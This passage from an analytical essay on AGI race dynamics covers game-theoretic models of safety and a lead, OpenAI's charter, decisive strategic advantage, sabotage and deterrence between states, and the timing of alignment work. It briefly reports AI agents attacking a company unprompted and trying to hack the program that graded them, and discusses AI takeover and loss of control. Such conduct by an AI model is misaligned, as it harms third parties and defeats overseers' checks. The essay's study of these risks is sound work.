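Reducing enmity can help as much as removing competitors. If five teams have an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, their average risk falls from 83 to 67 per cent, about the same as if three of them had dropped out.

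The model also has versions in which teams know less. In one, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Each extra win is worth se, because s is the chance that the AI works and e is the difference between winning and watching a rival win. But if the team would have won anyway, it has only added x to the risk, so it loses x/n on average. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. The next table shows the average risk in all three versions when μ = 1.

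| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every column, and Armstrong and colleagues found the same in general. A team that cannot tell whether the race is close won't respond to a close race by cutting its precautions further. But the columns show averages over large and small leads. When two teams with e = 1 know that the gap between them is 0.8, the risk is 20 per cent, well below the 50 per cent they would face in ignorance. Publishing everyone's position would therefore make a race with a clear leader safer and a close race more dangerous.

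More teams usually mean more risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only the weak teams take risks, because a strong one expects to win anyway, and with many teams it is unlikely that all of them are weak. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. This happens only where capability matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues still think that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to change the number of teams.

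### What the model assumes

The model assumes that a single project would be safe, so it cannot be used as evidence of that. A team with no rivals wins whatever its score, so it has no reason to choose anything but s = 1. In the model, the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down. In reality they also use staff and computing power and delay revenue, so even a monopolist might skimp on them under pressure from its investors.

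The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, which no real developer does. Suppose that Δ = 0.3 and e = 0.5, so that the risk would normally be 40 per cent, but the follower overestimates its own chance of success by 0.1. It expects s − 0.3 + 0.1 from undercutting the leader and 0.5s from standing aside. To deter the follower from racing, the leader has to lower s from 0.6 to 0.4, which raises the risk to 60 per cent. If the follower's error is 0.15, the risk is 70 per cent, the same as if the two teams hated each other. A larger error doesn't raise the risk further, because the follower would already have to drop every precaution to draw level.

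So a follower that is merely overconfident can force a careful leader to take risks. Better evidence about safety would help even if it didn't make the systems safer, because the follower would be less likely to overestimate how safe its system is.

### A disaster that both sides would share

It is natural to think that competitors will hold back if the danger is great enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it makes no difference how great the danger is once a race is under way. Two players can each deploy AGI, which is worth V if it is aligned. The probability that it is aligned is π. Deploying costs I, a disaster costs each player D, and S is the share of the benefits that goes to the player who did not deploy. The expected payoffs are:

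Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however large D is.

If V = 100, π = 0.8, D = 500, I = 10 and S = 0, the leader can expect 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 and the follower −100. Deploying brings an expected loss, but letting the other side deploy brings a larger one. If D doubles to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −130 and −200, and leading is still better by 70. Tan calls the range of values of V for which a player deploys at an expected loss the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5 to 137.5, and doubling D raises the upper end to 262.5.

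Tan points out that a nuclear standoff is different because a state that refrains from striking first can expect peace to continue. The prospect of a more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, a player that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

But the example leaves out the case where neither player deploys. Both then get 0, which is better than −30, so two players who each expected the other to wait would both wait. Tan recognises this and cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the study describes a choice made before the race begins, whereas players already in a race assume the other side is accelerating. That may be true of Washington and Beijing today, but evidence that the rival had stopped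 could change this assumption.

The cancellation also requires π to be the same whoever deploys, which is a bigger problem when one player is behind, because a follower usually has to cut corners to deploy first. Suppose the follower's AGI would be aligned with probability 0.6, against 0.8 for the leader's. With the other numbers as before, the follower gets 60 − 200 − 10 = −150 if it deploys first and −100 if it stands aside, so it stands aside. If D doubles, the figures become −350 and −200, which gives it even more reason to stand aside. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but in their model the follower can only win by accepting a higher chance of one, so the danger does deter it. Tan's result therefore applies mainly to rivals who are level and equally safe.

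A follower may still want to race if it believes its own AGI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. The difference between leading and following includes the term D(π of own system − π of rival's system), which Tan calls the saviour premium. If a laboratory believes that its own AGI would be aligned with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.6, the premium is 100 when D = 500. It would then want to deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it, to keep the rival from doing so. Two laboratories can each believe that their own system is more likely to be aligned, and a larger D then makes both hurry more. Tan sees this reasoning in how Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have justified their companies' work.

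Tan expects that a limited accident, a "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself, because it would raise everyone's estimate of D, and D cancels out. It could even speed up the race if each side believed itself to be the safer one. But Tan overlooks that an accident people could trace to skipped tests would also lower a rushed follower's estimate of its own π, giving it a reason to stop.

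Outside verification could help for the same reason, but its effect depends on what it reveals. If monitoring shows that the follower will be unable to deploy AGI for a long time, Tan expects the leader to stop worrying about being overtaken and base its decisions on the system's merits. But if it shows a follower that the leader is about to finish, the follower may rush out an unsafe system while it still can.

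### Second place and leaders that stumble

Finishing second may be worth a good deal in practice, although the argument so far has assumed that a follower loses little by stopping. Developers who trail the leaders can still sell systems that are cheaper or better suited to particular customers. States may have even stronger reasons to finish, as the Soviet Union did when it built an atomic bomb after the Americans had used theirs.

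If second place pays well, a follower has less reason to race, though it still has a reason to finish. A company that expects a comfortable income as number two can run all its tests and launch a few months later. It then no longer puts much pressure on the leader to cut corners, which is most of what matters for safety.

It is less clear how large a share of the benefits the follower must get. With Tan's numbers, giving the follower a quarter raises the value at which a player will deploy only from 12.5 to 25. The follower would need about 48 per cent for players to delay deployment until it was good for the two of them together. Tan suggests arranging this through windfall clauses, which are agreements to share the profits of AGI. The required share is so high because disaster no longer enters the comparison, so only the cost of deployment holds players back, and that cost is small. In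 the model of Armstrong and colleagues, smaller concessions also help. If sharing lowers enmity from 1 to 0.75, a lead of 0.3 gives a risk of 60 per cent instead of 70.

A follower may also keep going because the leader could lose its place. The lead on Epoch AI's index has changed often, so a company in second place has recent evidence that waiting for a mistake can work. In the patent example with a prize of 200, a 30 per cent chance of winning was enough to justify the cost. A follower might estimate its chances to be that high if it thought the leader could suffer a failed training run, a lawsuit or a long safety pause. Fudenberg has also developed a model with Koh in which followers keep racing.

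A careful leader wants followers to trust it, because a follower that trusts the leader has less reason to race. But if the leader announces that it will use its whole lead to pause for safety testing, followers learn that they have a chance to catch up. To persuade them to stop racing, the leader would need to convince them that it would be careful and that they would still lose.

### OpenAI's promise to stop

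In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before it did. The company warned of a late race without time for adequate precautions. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

The conditions resemble those in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If another project shares OpenAI's values and is safety-conscious, e is low and s is high, so OpenAI would lose little by letting it win. Helping that project would also increase its lead over everyone else, which standing aside would not do.

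OpenAI's promise could reduce risk long before anyone invoked it. If OpenAI were the only follower, and the leader was sure that OpenAI would not try to overtake it, the leader could take full precautions even with a one-week lead. If there were other followers, the leader would also need either a large enough lead over the closest of them or the same promise from each.

The trigger is hard to apply when several companies are close together. The leads that now separate them are much shorter than two years, so if one laboratory had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, two or three others might too, possibly including OpenAI. On a strict reading, OpenAI should help whichever suitable project is slightly ahead. On a looser reading, the clause applies only when another project is clearly going to build AGI first, which has not obviously happened yet. OpenAI was still competing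 with Anthropic and Google at the end of 2026, which is consistent with the looser reading but also with having given up on the promise.

The charter named no outside judge, so OpenAI would also have to decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough to deserve its help. It would be deciding when it had the most to lose by saying yes, and a company that believes it is more cautious than its rivals will rarely reach that conclusion. The charter was not a contract with any other laboratory, so a rival that slowed down in reliance on it would have had little protection if OpenAI kept going.

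## When a leader could stop its rivals

A follower that would do better to stop can still carry on, unless the leader can wreck its training runs, cut off its chips or frighten its government into shutting it down. If the leader can do any of these, competition is futile in the third sense.

### What makes an advantage decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a project's strategic advantage decisive if it is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". People who want the United States to win seldom use the term. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that Dario Amodei, for example, writes instead of "robust military superiority", which is a much weaker advantage. The United States has had military superiority over North Korea for decades and still can't make it give up its nuclear weapons.

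Market dominance gives a leader even less power. A company that sold 90 per cent of the world's AI could raise prices and drive out competitors, but a court could break it up. Followers often overcome a first-mover advantage, such as the customers and reputation a company gains by arriving early. *Decisive Economic Advantage* considers an intermediate case, in which an economic lead compounds instead of eroding. The leader could then afford an army, but would still have to build one.

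A project with a decisive strategic advantage would have the ability to create a singleton, which is a world order, but it might never use that ability.

Stopping rival AI projects may take much less power than dominating the world. A leader that could secretly corrupt training runs in three foreign data centres would make competition futile for their owners, even if it couldn't capture a town. A government can use its courts and police to stop a company on its own territory, even without advanced AI.

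### Speed and lag

Bostrom argues that whether one project gets a decisive advantage depends on how long the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes, compared with how far the second project is behind the first. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it together and none will be far enough ahead to dominate. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen. *The Polarity Problem* applies the same comparison to AI systems that seek power for themselves, and adds that for one system to dominate, the others must still be too weak to defend themselves when it becomes powerful.

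Bostrom looked at the strategic technologies of the Cold War to see what lags are typical. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. The Americans launched a satellite about four months after Sputnik, and put a man in space three weeks after Yuri Gagarin's flight. The Soviet Union took about five years to match American missiles that carried several independently aimed warheads. Lags of four to eight months between today's best closed and open AI models are well within this range.

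With lags like these, a two-month transition would probably involve only one project at a time, and a ten-year transition would involve several at once. Forethought's estimates of a software explosion, described earlier, suggest a length in between, where comparing the lag with the length of the transition doesn't show whether projects would overlap.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even a gradual transition could produce one dominant project. He assumed that AI would change the world as the industrial revolution did, but ten to a hundred times faster. In the industrial age, a country thirty years ahead in military technology could have beaten much stronger opponents. At ten times the speed, a three-year lead would be enough, and at a hundred times, a lead of about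 four months. He estimated a chance of 30 per cent or more that some project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo's argument works only if lags stay the same length while everything else speeds up. If rivals also copy ten times faster, a four-month lag shrinks to twelve days and gives the leader no more advantage than before. Some parts of catching up, such as reproducing an algorithm, probably would speed up that much, but building power stations wouldn't. The argument is therefore stronger for leads in computing power than for leads in ideas.

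### From better AI to control over rivals

A project that finishes the transition first still has to turn its AI into power over other people. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note labelled work in progress, outlines how this might happen. Whoever governs the project decides what its AGI will obey, and so controls the systems that the AGI builds. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project soon becomes the only one with superintelligence. It might then automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or block rival projects by sabotage, persuasion or force. The note describes this list as speculative.

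A leader can stop its rivals only if at least five conditions hold, and the first is a wide enough gap in capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) think advocates of racing imagine some level of AI that defeats anyone one level below it. They find it at least as plausible that a leader would need to be at level 30 to defeat rivals at level 15. An intelligence explosion could open a gap that wide. In the earlier growth example, a five-week lead became an elevenfold advantage, but only until growth levelled off and the follower caught up.

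The leader must also protect its technology from theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which requires withstanding the best-resourced state hackers when the target is their top priority. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and a few months of hurried repairs wouldn't get them to level 5. A leader's own AI might find and fix security holes sooner, but it is unclear whether AI will help defenders more than attackers. If the leader hides its advantage, it can't use it to threaten rivals and has to act without warning, but revealing the advantage gives them time to respond.

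Turning better AI into military power may take longer than the lead lasts. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thinks the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. But the coalition had spent decades buying its weapons and months shipping them to the Gulf. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe suggesting that countries have been slow to turn earlier general-purpose technologies into military dominance. If strength depends mainly on having huge numbers of drones, the leader needs factories, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software.

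Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories eventually. He also thinks the first superintelligences might not need factories, because they could shut down older militaries by hacking. Hacking is the obvious method for a leader that only wants to stop other AI projects, since those projects run on computers.

Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence could also neutralise rivals' nuclear weapons by finding the quietest submarines, sending mouse-sized drones to sabotage launchers, and mass-producing interceptors for any remaining missiles. As evidence that missile defence can work, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders stopped about 99 per cent of some 300 missiles. Against 300 nuclear warheads, the same success rate would let three through. Similarly, if a rival has twelve submarines at sea and the leader has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, the leader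 has only a 54 per cent chance of finding them all, and it can't rehearse the attack.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall et al. are less sure, and suggest that people trying to predict whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a fair reason to doubt any confident answer, including Aschenbrenner's statement that it would be "no contest".

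Nuclear weapons are also better at deterring invasion than at deterring a computer virus. A government would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war because a training run had failed for reasons it couldn't determine. So if a leader could hide its role, it might be able to stop its rivals' AI projects for some time without first defeating their nuclear deterrents.

Finally, the leader has to be willing to act and in control of its AI. Bostrom thought that human organisations might not exploit a decisive advantage, because their members disagree and dislike large risks. A private company's own government can also monitor it and take it over. Forethought considers a company the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world. A government project has no such supervisor, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until it shared the model weights.

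The circumstances that create a large gap may also make control harder to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rapid intelligence explosion leaves less time for caution, which makes it more likely that no human group controls the resulting system. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes further. It argues that researchers have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligence, so it makes no difference who builds it. If so, any decisive strategic advantage would go to the system rather than to its makers.

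Domination looks improbable because it requires all five conditions, but a fast explosion would make several of them more likely at once. If each condition had a 45 per cent chance and they were independent, all five would hold about 2 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that there is a 30 per cent chance of a fast explosion, and that each condition has an 80 per cent chance if it happens and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has a 45 per cent chance overall, but all five now hold about 10 per cent of the time, almost always in the fast case. If a fast explosion left only a 30 per cent chance of keeping control, all five would hold about 4 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who expect a fast explosion take the danger much more seriously than people who don't.

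### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. It did not use those four years to try to stop the Soviet programme by force.

The United States had few bombs for much of that time. According to declassified figures, it had two at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but wouldn't by itself bring surrender. Soviet troops could still have overrun much of western Europe, and that threat gave the Soviet Union a deterrent before it had a bomb.

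American leaders also thought they had more time. The Central Intelligence Agency judged mid-1953 to be the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. It didn't know that spies had made the work much easier. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was closely based on it. Washington would have had to start a war over a danger it believed was years away, and it could not reliably find the Soviet programme's sites.

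Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly. Bertrand Russell argued for threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. But a surprise attack on a recent ally would have been very hard to justify to American voters, and President Truman's government never adopted a policy of preventive war. In 1946 it offered the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic facilities and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the talks failed.

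The United States had the widest possible lead in one technology, the atomic bomb, but it lacked most of the other conditions for stopping a rival. Spies got through its security, it built bombs slowly, the Soviet army could retaliate, and the government was unwilling to strike.

AI might make several of these things easier for a leader. An advanced AI system might help design its successor, which an atomic bomb can't do, and a leader with enough computers could run a million copies of it within days. Large data centres are also easier to find than secret Soviet laboratories were. Most importantly, a leader that could ruin a rival's training run without killing anyone would need much less resolve than Truman would have needed to bomb seventy cities. However, China now has hundreds of nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet Union had none in 1945. The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence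 that a leader may hesitate to start a terrible war, but not that it would refrain from quiet sabotage.

The nuclear case also shows that a follower may gain a great deal by finishing second. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that getting the bomb first mattered in the Second World War, but finds it less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. The Soviet Union suffered no lasting disadvantage from being four years behind, because the Americans hadn't used their lead to stop it from getting the bomb.

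### Attacking the leader before it is too late

A rival that expects to lose the ability to resist has a reason to attack while it still can. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this point to argue that the assumptions that justify a US race to superintelligence also make war more likely. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and if states are rational and put survival first, the United States has reason to race, but China has the same reason to stop it from winning. They argue that these assumptions also make loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely.

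A simple calculation shows what the rival has to weigh. Let p be the probability that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it, L the rival's loss if that happens, q the probability that an attack on the leader's project would prevent it, and C the cost of attacking. The rival gains by attacking if

pqL > C.

Suppose L is 100 and C is 20. If an attack is sure to work, it is worthwhile for the rival once p exceeds 20 per cent. If it works half the time, p must exceed 40 per cent. A growing lead raises p, so it can make the rival more likely to attack. The leader can counter this by protecting its data centres, which lowers q, or by convincing the rival that defeat would be bearable, which lowers L.

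Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why the two sides of this inequality may be far apart. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which keeps p low. Cyberattacks may fail, and other data centres may survive. C also includes the risk of nuclear war, since China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking the other over research that looks harmless. But they think the calculation could change if one side's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Such a crisis could easily start in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

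Misjudgement adds to the danger. Nobody can measure AI capability the way satellites can count missiles, so two governments may each believe that they are stronger. A government that fears for its nuclear forces may also keep them ready to launch at shorter notice, or let computers decide when to launch, even if the attack it fears is impossible.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, proposes using these threats as a deterrent. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would respond with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and as a last resort physical strikes on data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would make the bid. The paper also suggests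 building large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

Under this arrangement, a large lead loses much of its value. A follower two years behind with no hope of catching up may still be able to stop the leader, because wrecking a training run is easier than matching it.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue against this in their reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic, but they see several ways the arrangement could break down. Better algorithms and chips will keep reducing the computing power needed for a given system, and developers may learn to spread training across many sites, so rivals would eventually have no obvious target. If the leader's AI becomes good at defending computers, sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, leaving rivals with only missiles. Deterrence also requires everyone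 to believe in the arrangement. A government that hasn't understood the threat may keep developing its AI. A government may also wrongly suspect a secret training run and bomb a data centre that is doing something else.

They also warn that states living under mutual threat would want AI systems that are good at outwitting and overpowering human adversaries, and that training such systems could make misalignment more likely. On the other hand, a few years of delay would allow more safety research and diplomacy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear war, and they conclude that deterrence deserves further study. Deterrence looks weak as a permanent arrangement because the AI development it forbids gets cheaper every year.

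### Aschenbrenner's case for a commanding lead

Aschenbrenner also expects a period in which states are tempted to strike first, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks a close race is the most dangerous situation, because each side would rush through its intelligence explosion for fear of the other. A democratic alliance with a two-month lead would have no room for caution, while one with a two-year lead might be able to delay for six months at a critical moment and still be ahead.

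He has little faith in a treaty between equals. If a few months' lead in AI can be decisive, a state that secretly broke the treaty could win before the others noticed. Cold War arms control was more stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, and a few hundred extra wouldn't have changed much. So he wants the alliance to win first and negotiate afterwards. Once China sees that it will lose, the alliance would offer to leave it alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if it accepts rules on safety and non-proliferation.

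China would accept the deal only once it was sure enough of losing, but it would reach that conclusion while it could still attack. Aschenbrenner himself writes that there would be a limited window in which to disable the enemy's computing clusters before someone had "irreversibly pulled away". Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume that China would let this window pass without attacking, and that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government with acceptable losses.

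China would also have to trust the promise to leave it alone. The stronger the alliance, the less believable that promise, because the alliance could break it without being punished. Forethought's note suggests giving outsiders major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, because fear of a world government run by someone else could otherwise drive them to theft, reckless haste or military strikes. The assurances would be more credible if China received something it could keep, such as its own copy of a powerful system, but that would reduce the alliance's lead.

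Aschenbrenner could reply that refusing to race doesn't remove these dangers if China races anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to answer this with a set of payoffs. In the usual argument for racing, two states each get 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They lower each state's payoff from 2 to 1 if both race, because of the risk of catastrophe, and lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not achieve domination.

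| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But a state that races still does better than one that holds back if its rival races, and just as well if its rival holds back. Doubts about domination alone therefore don't defeat the case for racing. The argument against racing also depends on their other claim, that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

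The table can be used to calculate how much more likely a state's racing must make its rival to race before holding back is the better choice. If the rival races with probability q when the state holds back, holding back is worth 3(1 − q). If the rival races with probability r when the state races, racing is worth 3(1 − r) + r, or 3 − 2r. Holding back is therefore better when r is more than 1.5 times q. If China would race with a probability of 20 per cent anyway, American racing would have to raise that above 30 per cent. If the probability is already 80 per cent, holding back would be worse even if American racing made Chinese racing certain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the figure of 1.5 is illustrative. A race that might end in human extinction could deserve a payoff below zero, in which case a state should hold back even if it is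 sure that its rival will race.

Much therefore depends on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, see no clear public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. But a secret programme would look the same from outside, and Aschenbrenner has the same worry about treaties.

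### Altman's third endgame

In October 2026 The Information reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described to his staff three possible endgames for superintelligence, including one in which a single company could stop all the others. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* summarises them. In the first, which Altman reportedly favours, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency audits the most powerful systems. In the second, the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the main laboratories merge or work through one consortium, as physicists do at CERN. In the third, the "Eliezer plan", a self-improving AI makes one company so dominant in the economy that it can "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train and run AI.

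Altman called the third endgame "terrible". Inc. Russia reports that he mentioned it for completeness, and that he complained that there were too few workable proposals to limit the speed of AI development. He also said OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its rivals. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), OpenAI plans to decide within a year which path to support. His dislike of the third endgame fits his posts from that September, quoted in Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), which warned that one country or one laboratory could end up with too much power.

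The accounts are unclear about what "melting" would involve. Infobae and Inc. Russia describe a company rich enough to cut off its rivals' access to chips. It could do that by outbidding them for every new chip, which would take years and give governments plenty of time to intervene. Disabling chips that rivals already own, unlike outbidding, would require something close to a decisive strategic advantage. It would also be an attack, and if the rivals were abroad, their governments might treat it as an act of war.

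The phrase comes from an older debate about "pivotal acts". Yudkowsky uses the term for an action, made possible by advanced AI, that permanently changes the situation for the better, usually by preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he gave the example of burning all the world's GPUs. He said he wasn't proposing this, but using it to indicate roughly how powerful an AI the job would need. The purpose was to prevent a catastrophe, and a project could in principle give up its power after carrying out such an act. In Altman's version the developer stops its rivals and keeps the proceeds. The name also no longer describes what Yudkowsky wants, because since 2023 he has called for governments to halt advanced AI development together, and to destroy data centres that break the agreement.

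Good intentions wouldn't make a pivotal act much easier for others to accept. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that a laboratory planning to stop everyone else by force would frighten its rivals and make cooperation harder long before it could carry out the plan. Rivals can't easily tell whether a company wants to save the world or control it, and they have reason to resist in either case.

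A government might attempt something similar. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States could run a national programme, makes developing "AI-powered denial capabilities" that would let the country stabilise the strategic environment a key objective. The published version redacts the description of these capabilities but warns that they would be useless if the AI behaved unpredictably or carried out its instructions with disastrous side effects. A leader that wants to stop its rivals with AI therefore has to solve much of the alignment problem before they catch up.

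## How a lead changes the time left for alignment work

A leader has to finish its alignment work before its systems reach a dangerous level, at which a misaligned system could do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows exactly where that level is, but Anthropic's chief executive thinks it may be near. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried in September that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A lead affects both when the leader reaches the dangerous level and how long it can wait there.

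### Why a large lead could leave less time

A project usually gets ahead by going faster. If it buys more chips or automates more of its research, it reaches the dangerous level sooner, and one project reaching it is enough to endanger everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks a company at the front has more power to pull its rivals towards better safety practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example makes others race towards superintelligence too, and that a company can also set a good example from second place.

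If one project is two years ahead, its management also decides when AI reaches a dangerous level of capability, and everyone else's alignment work has to be ready by a date they may not know. No project has this much control when several are weeks apart, because a pause by any one of them changes the date by only a few weeks.

Researchers outside the leading project can study only what it shows them. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models inside the company for months. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Institute for Progress, August 2026) that much of the best information about automated AI research also stays inside these companies. In 2020, OpenAI still published details of GPT-3's design, training and data. A company in close competition has to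 release good models or lose customers, but one that is far ahead can keep its best system to itself. University researchers might then spend the last year before AI reaches the dangerous level studying a system that the leader had long since replaced.

If all this is true, the world has to finish its alignment work sooner, and fewer people can do the part that matters most. But a leader can also get ahead because its rivals suffer setbacks or lose access to chips, in which case AGI doesn't arrive any sooner. A leader that controls when AGI arrives can also delay it.

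### Why it could leave more time

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith uses the phrase "burning a lead" for when a cautious leader slows down by itself and spends the time on safety, without falling behind. Aschenbrenner describes the same idea in *Situational Awareness*, where he writes that "every month of lead will matter for safety too" and that the leader could "cash in" parts of its lead. The leader wouldn't have to stop completely, since it could instead move a large share of its computing power from capabilities to alignment research for a while.

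The leader would do this near the dangerous level because it would then have the right systems to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment risks was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models an almost endless "gold mine". In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face unprompted and tried to hack the program that graded them. Researchers could not have learned how a large group of agents goes wrong together by studying a chatbot from 2023.

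On this view, it may even be good for companies that care about alignment to race to the dangerous point before companies that don't. Astral Codex Ten described this idea but called it academic as long as nobody knows how to align a system at that point. Carlsmith adds that a company that slows down to work on alignment gains only as much time as its lead, which may not be much if everybody is racing for a lead they can use this way later.

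### Early months and late months

We can compare the two arguments with simple arithmetic, using invented numbers. Suppose the leader has a lead of G months, will reach the dangerous level in T months, and will then pause for a fraction f of its lead. The total time for alignment work is T + fG months.

Now let the leader speed up by x months while the follower's date stays the same. The leader arrives at T − x and its lead grows to G + x, so the total becomes T − x + f(G + x). The change is

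−x(1 − f).

This is never positive, because a leader that wants to stay ahead can't spend more than its whole lead. Speeding up turns early months into late ones, and it loses some on the way. It can be worthwhile only if late months are better. If a month of pausing at the dangerous level is worth w early months, the speed-up changes the value of the available time by

x(wf − 1),

which is a gain only when w times f exceeds 1.

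The table shows the result for T = 24, G = 4, x = 6 and f = 1/2. In the last two rows, a late month counts as two or three early months.

| | Without the speed-up | With the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Leader reaches the dangerous level | month 24 | month 18 |
| Lead | 4 months | 10 months |
| Pause | 2 months | 5 months |
| Total time | 26 months | 23 months |
| Value if w = 2 | 28 | 28 |
| Value if w = 3 | 30 | 33 |

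The speed-up reduces the total time by three months. It makes no net difference if a late month is worth two early ones, and it helps if a late month is worth three.

The leader's willingness to pause matters as much as w. If it pauses for only a quarter of its lead, w has to exceed 4, and if it doesn't pause at all, no value of w is high enough. *Pause from behind losing heroically* treats the pause as a trade in which the leader decides how many months to give up for a given reduction in risk. A leader that sees little risk will therefore pause only briefly, even if a longer pause would have been useful.

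The table also favors the speed-up because it counts all early months equally. Going from 24 months to 18 gives researchers less time with every intermediate system, including those just short of the dangerous level, which are presumably almost as informative as the final one. If each of the six lost months counted as 1.5 ordinary early months, w would have to exceed 3.

### When followers speed up too

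So far the follower has ignored what the leader does. If it responds by arriving y months sooner, the lead grows by only x − y, and the speed-up helps only when

wf > x/(x − y).

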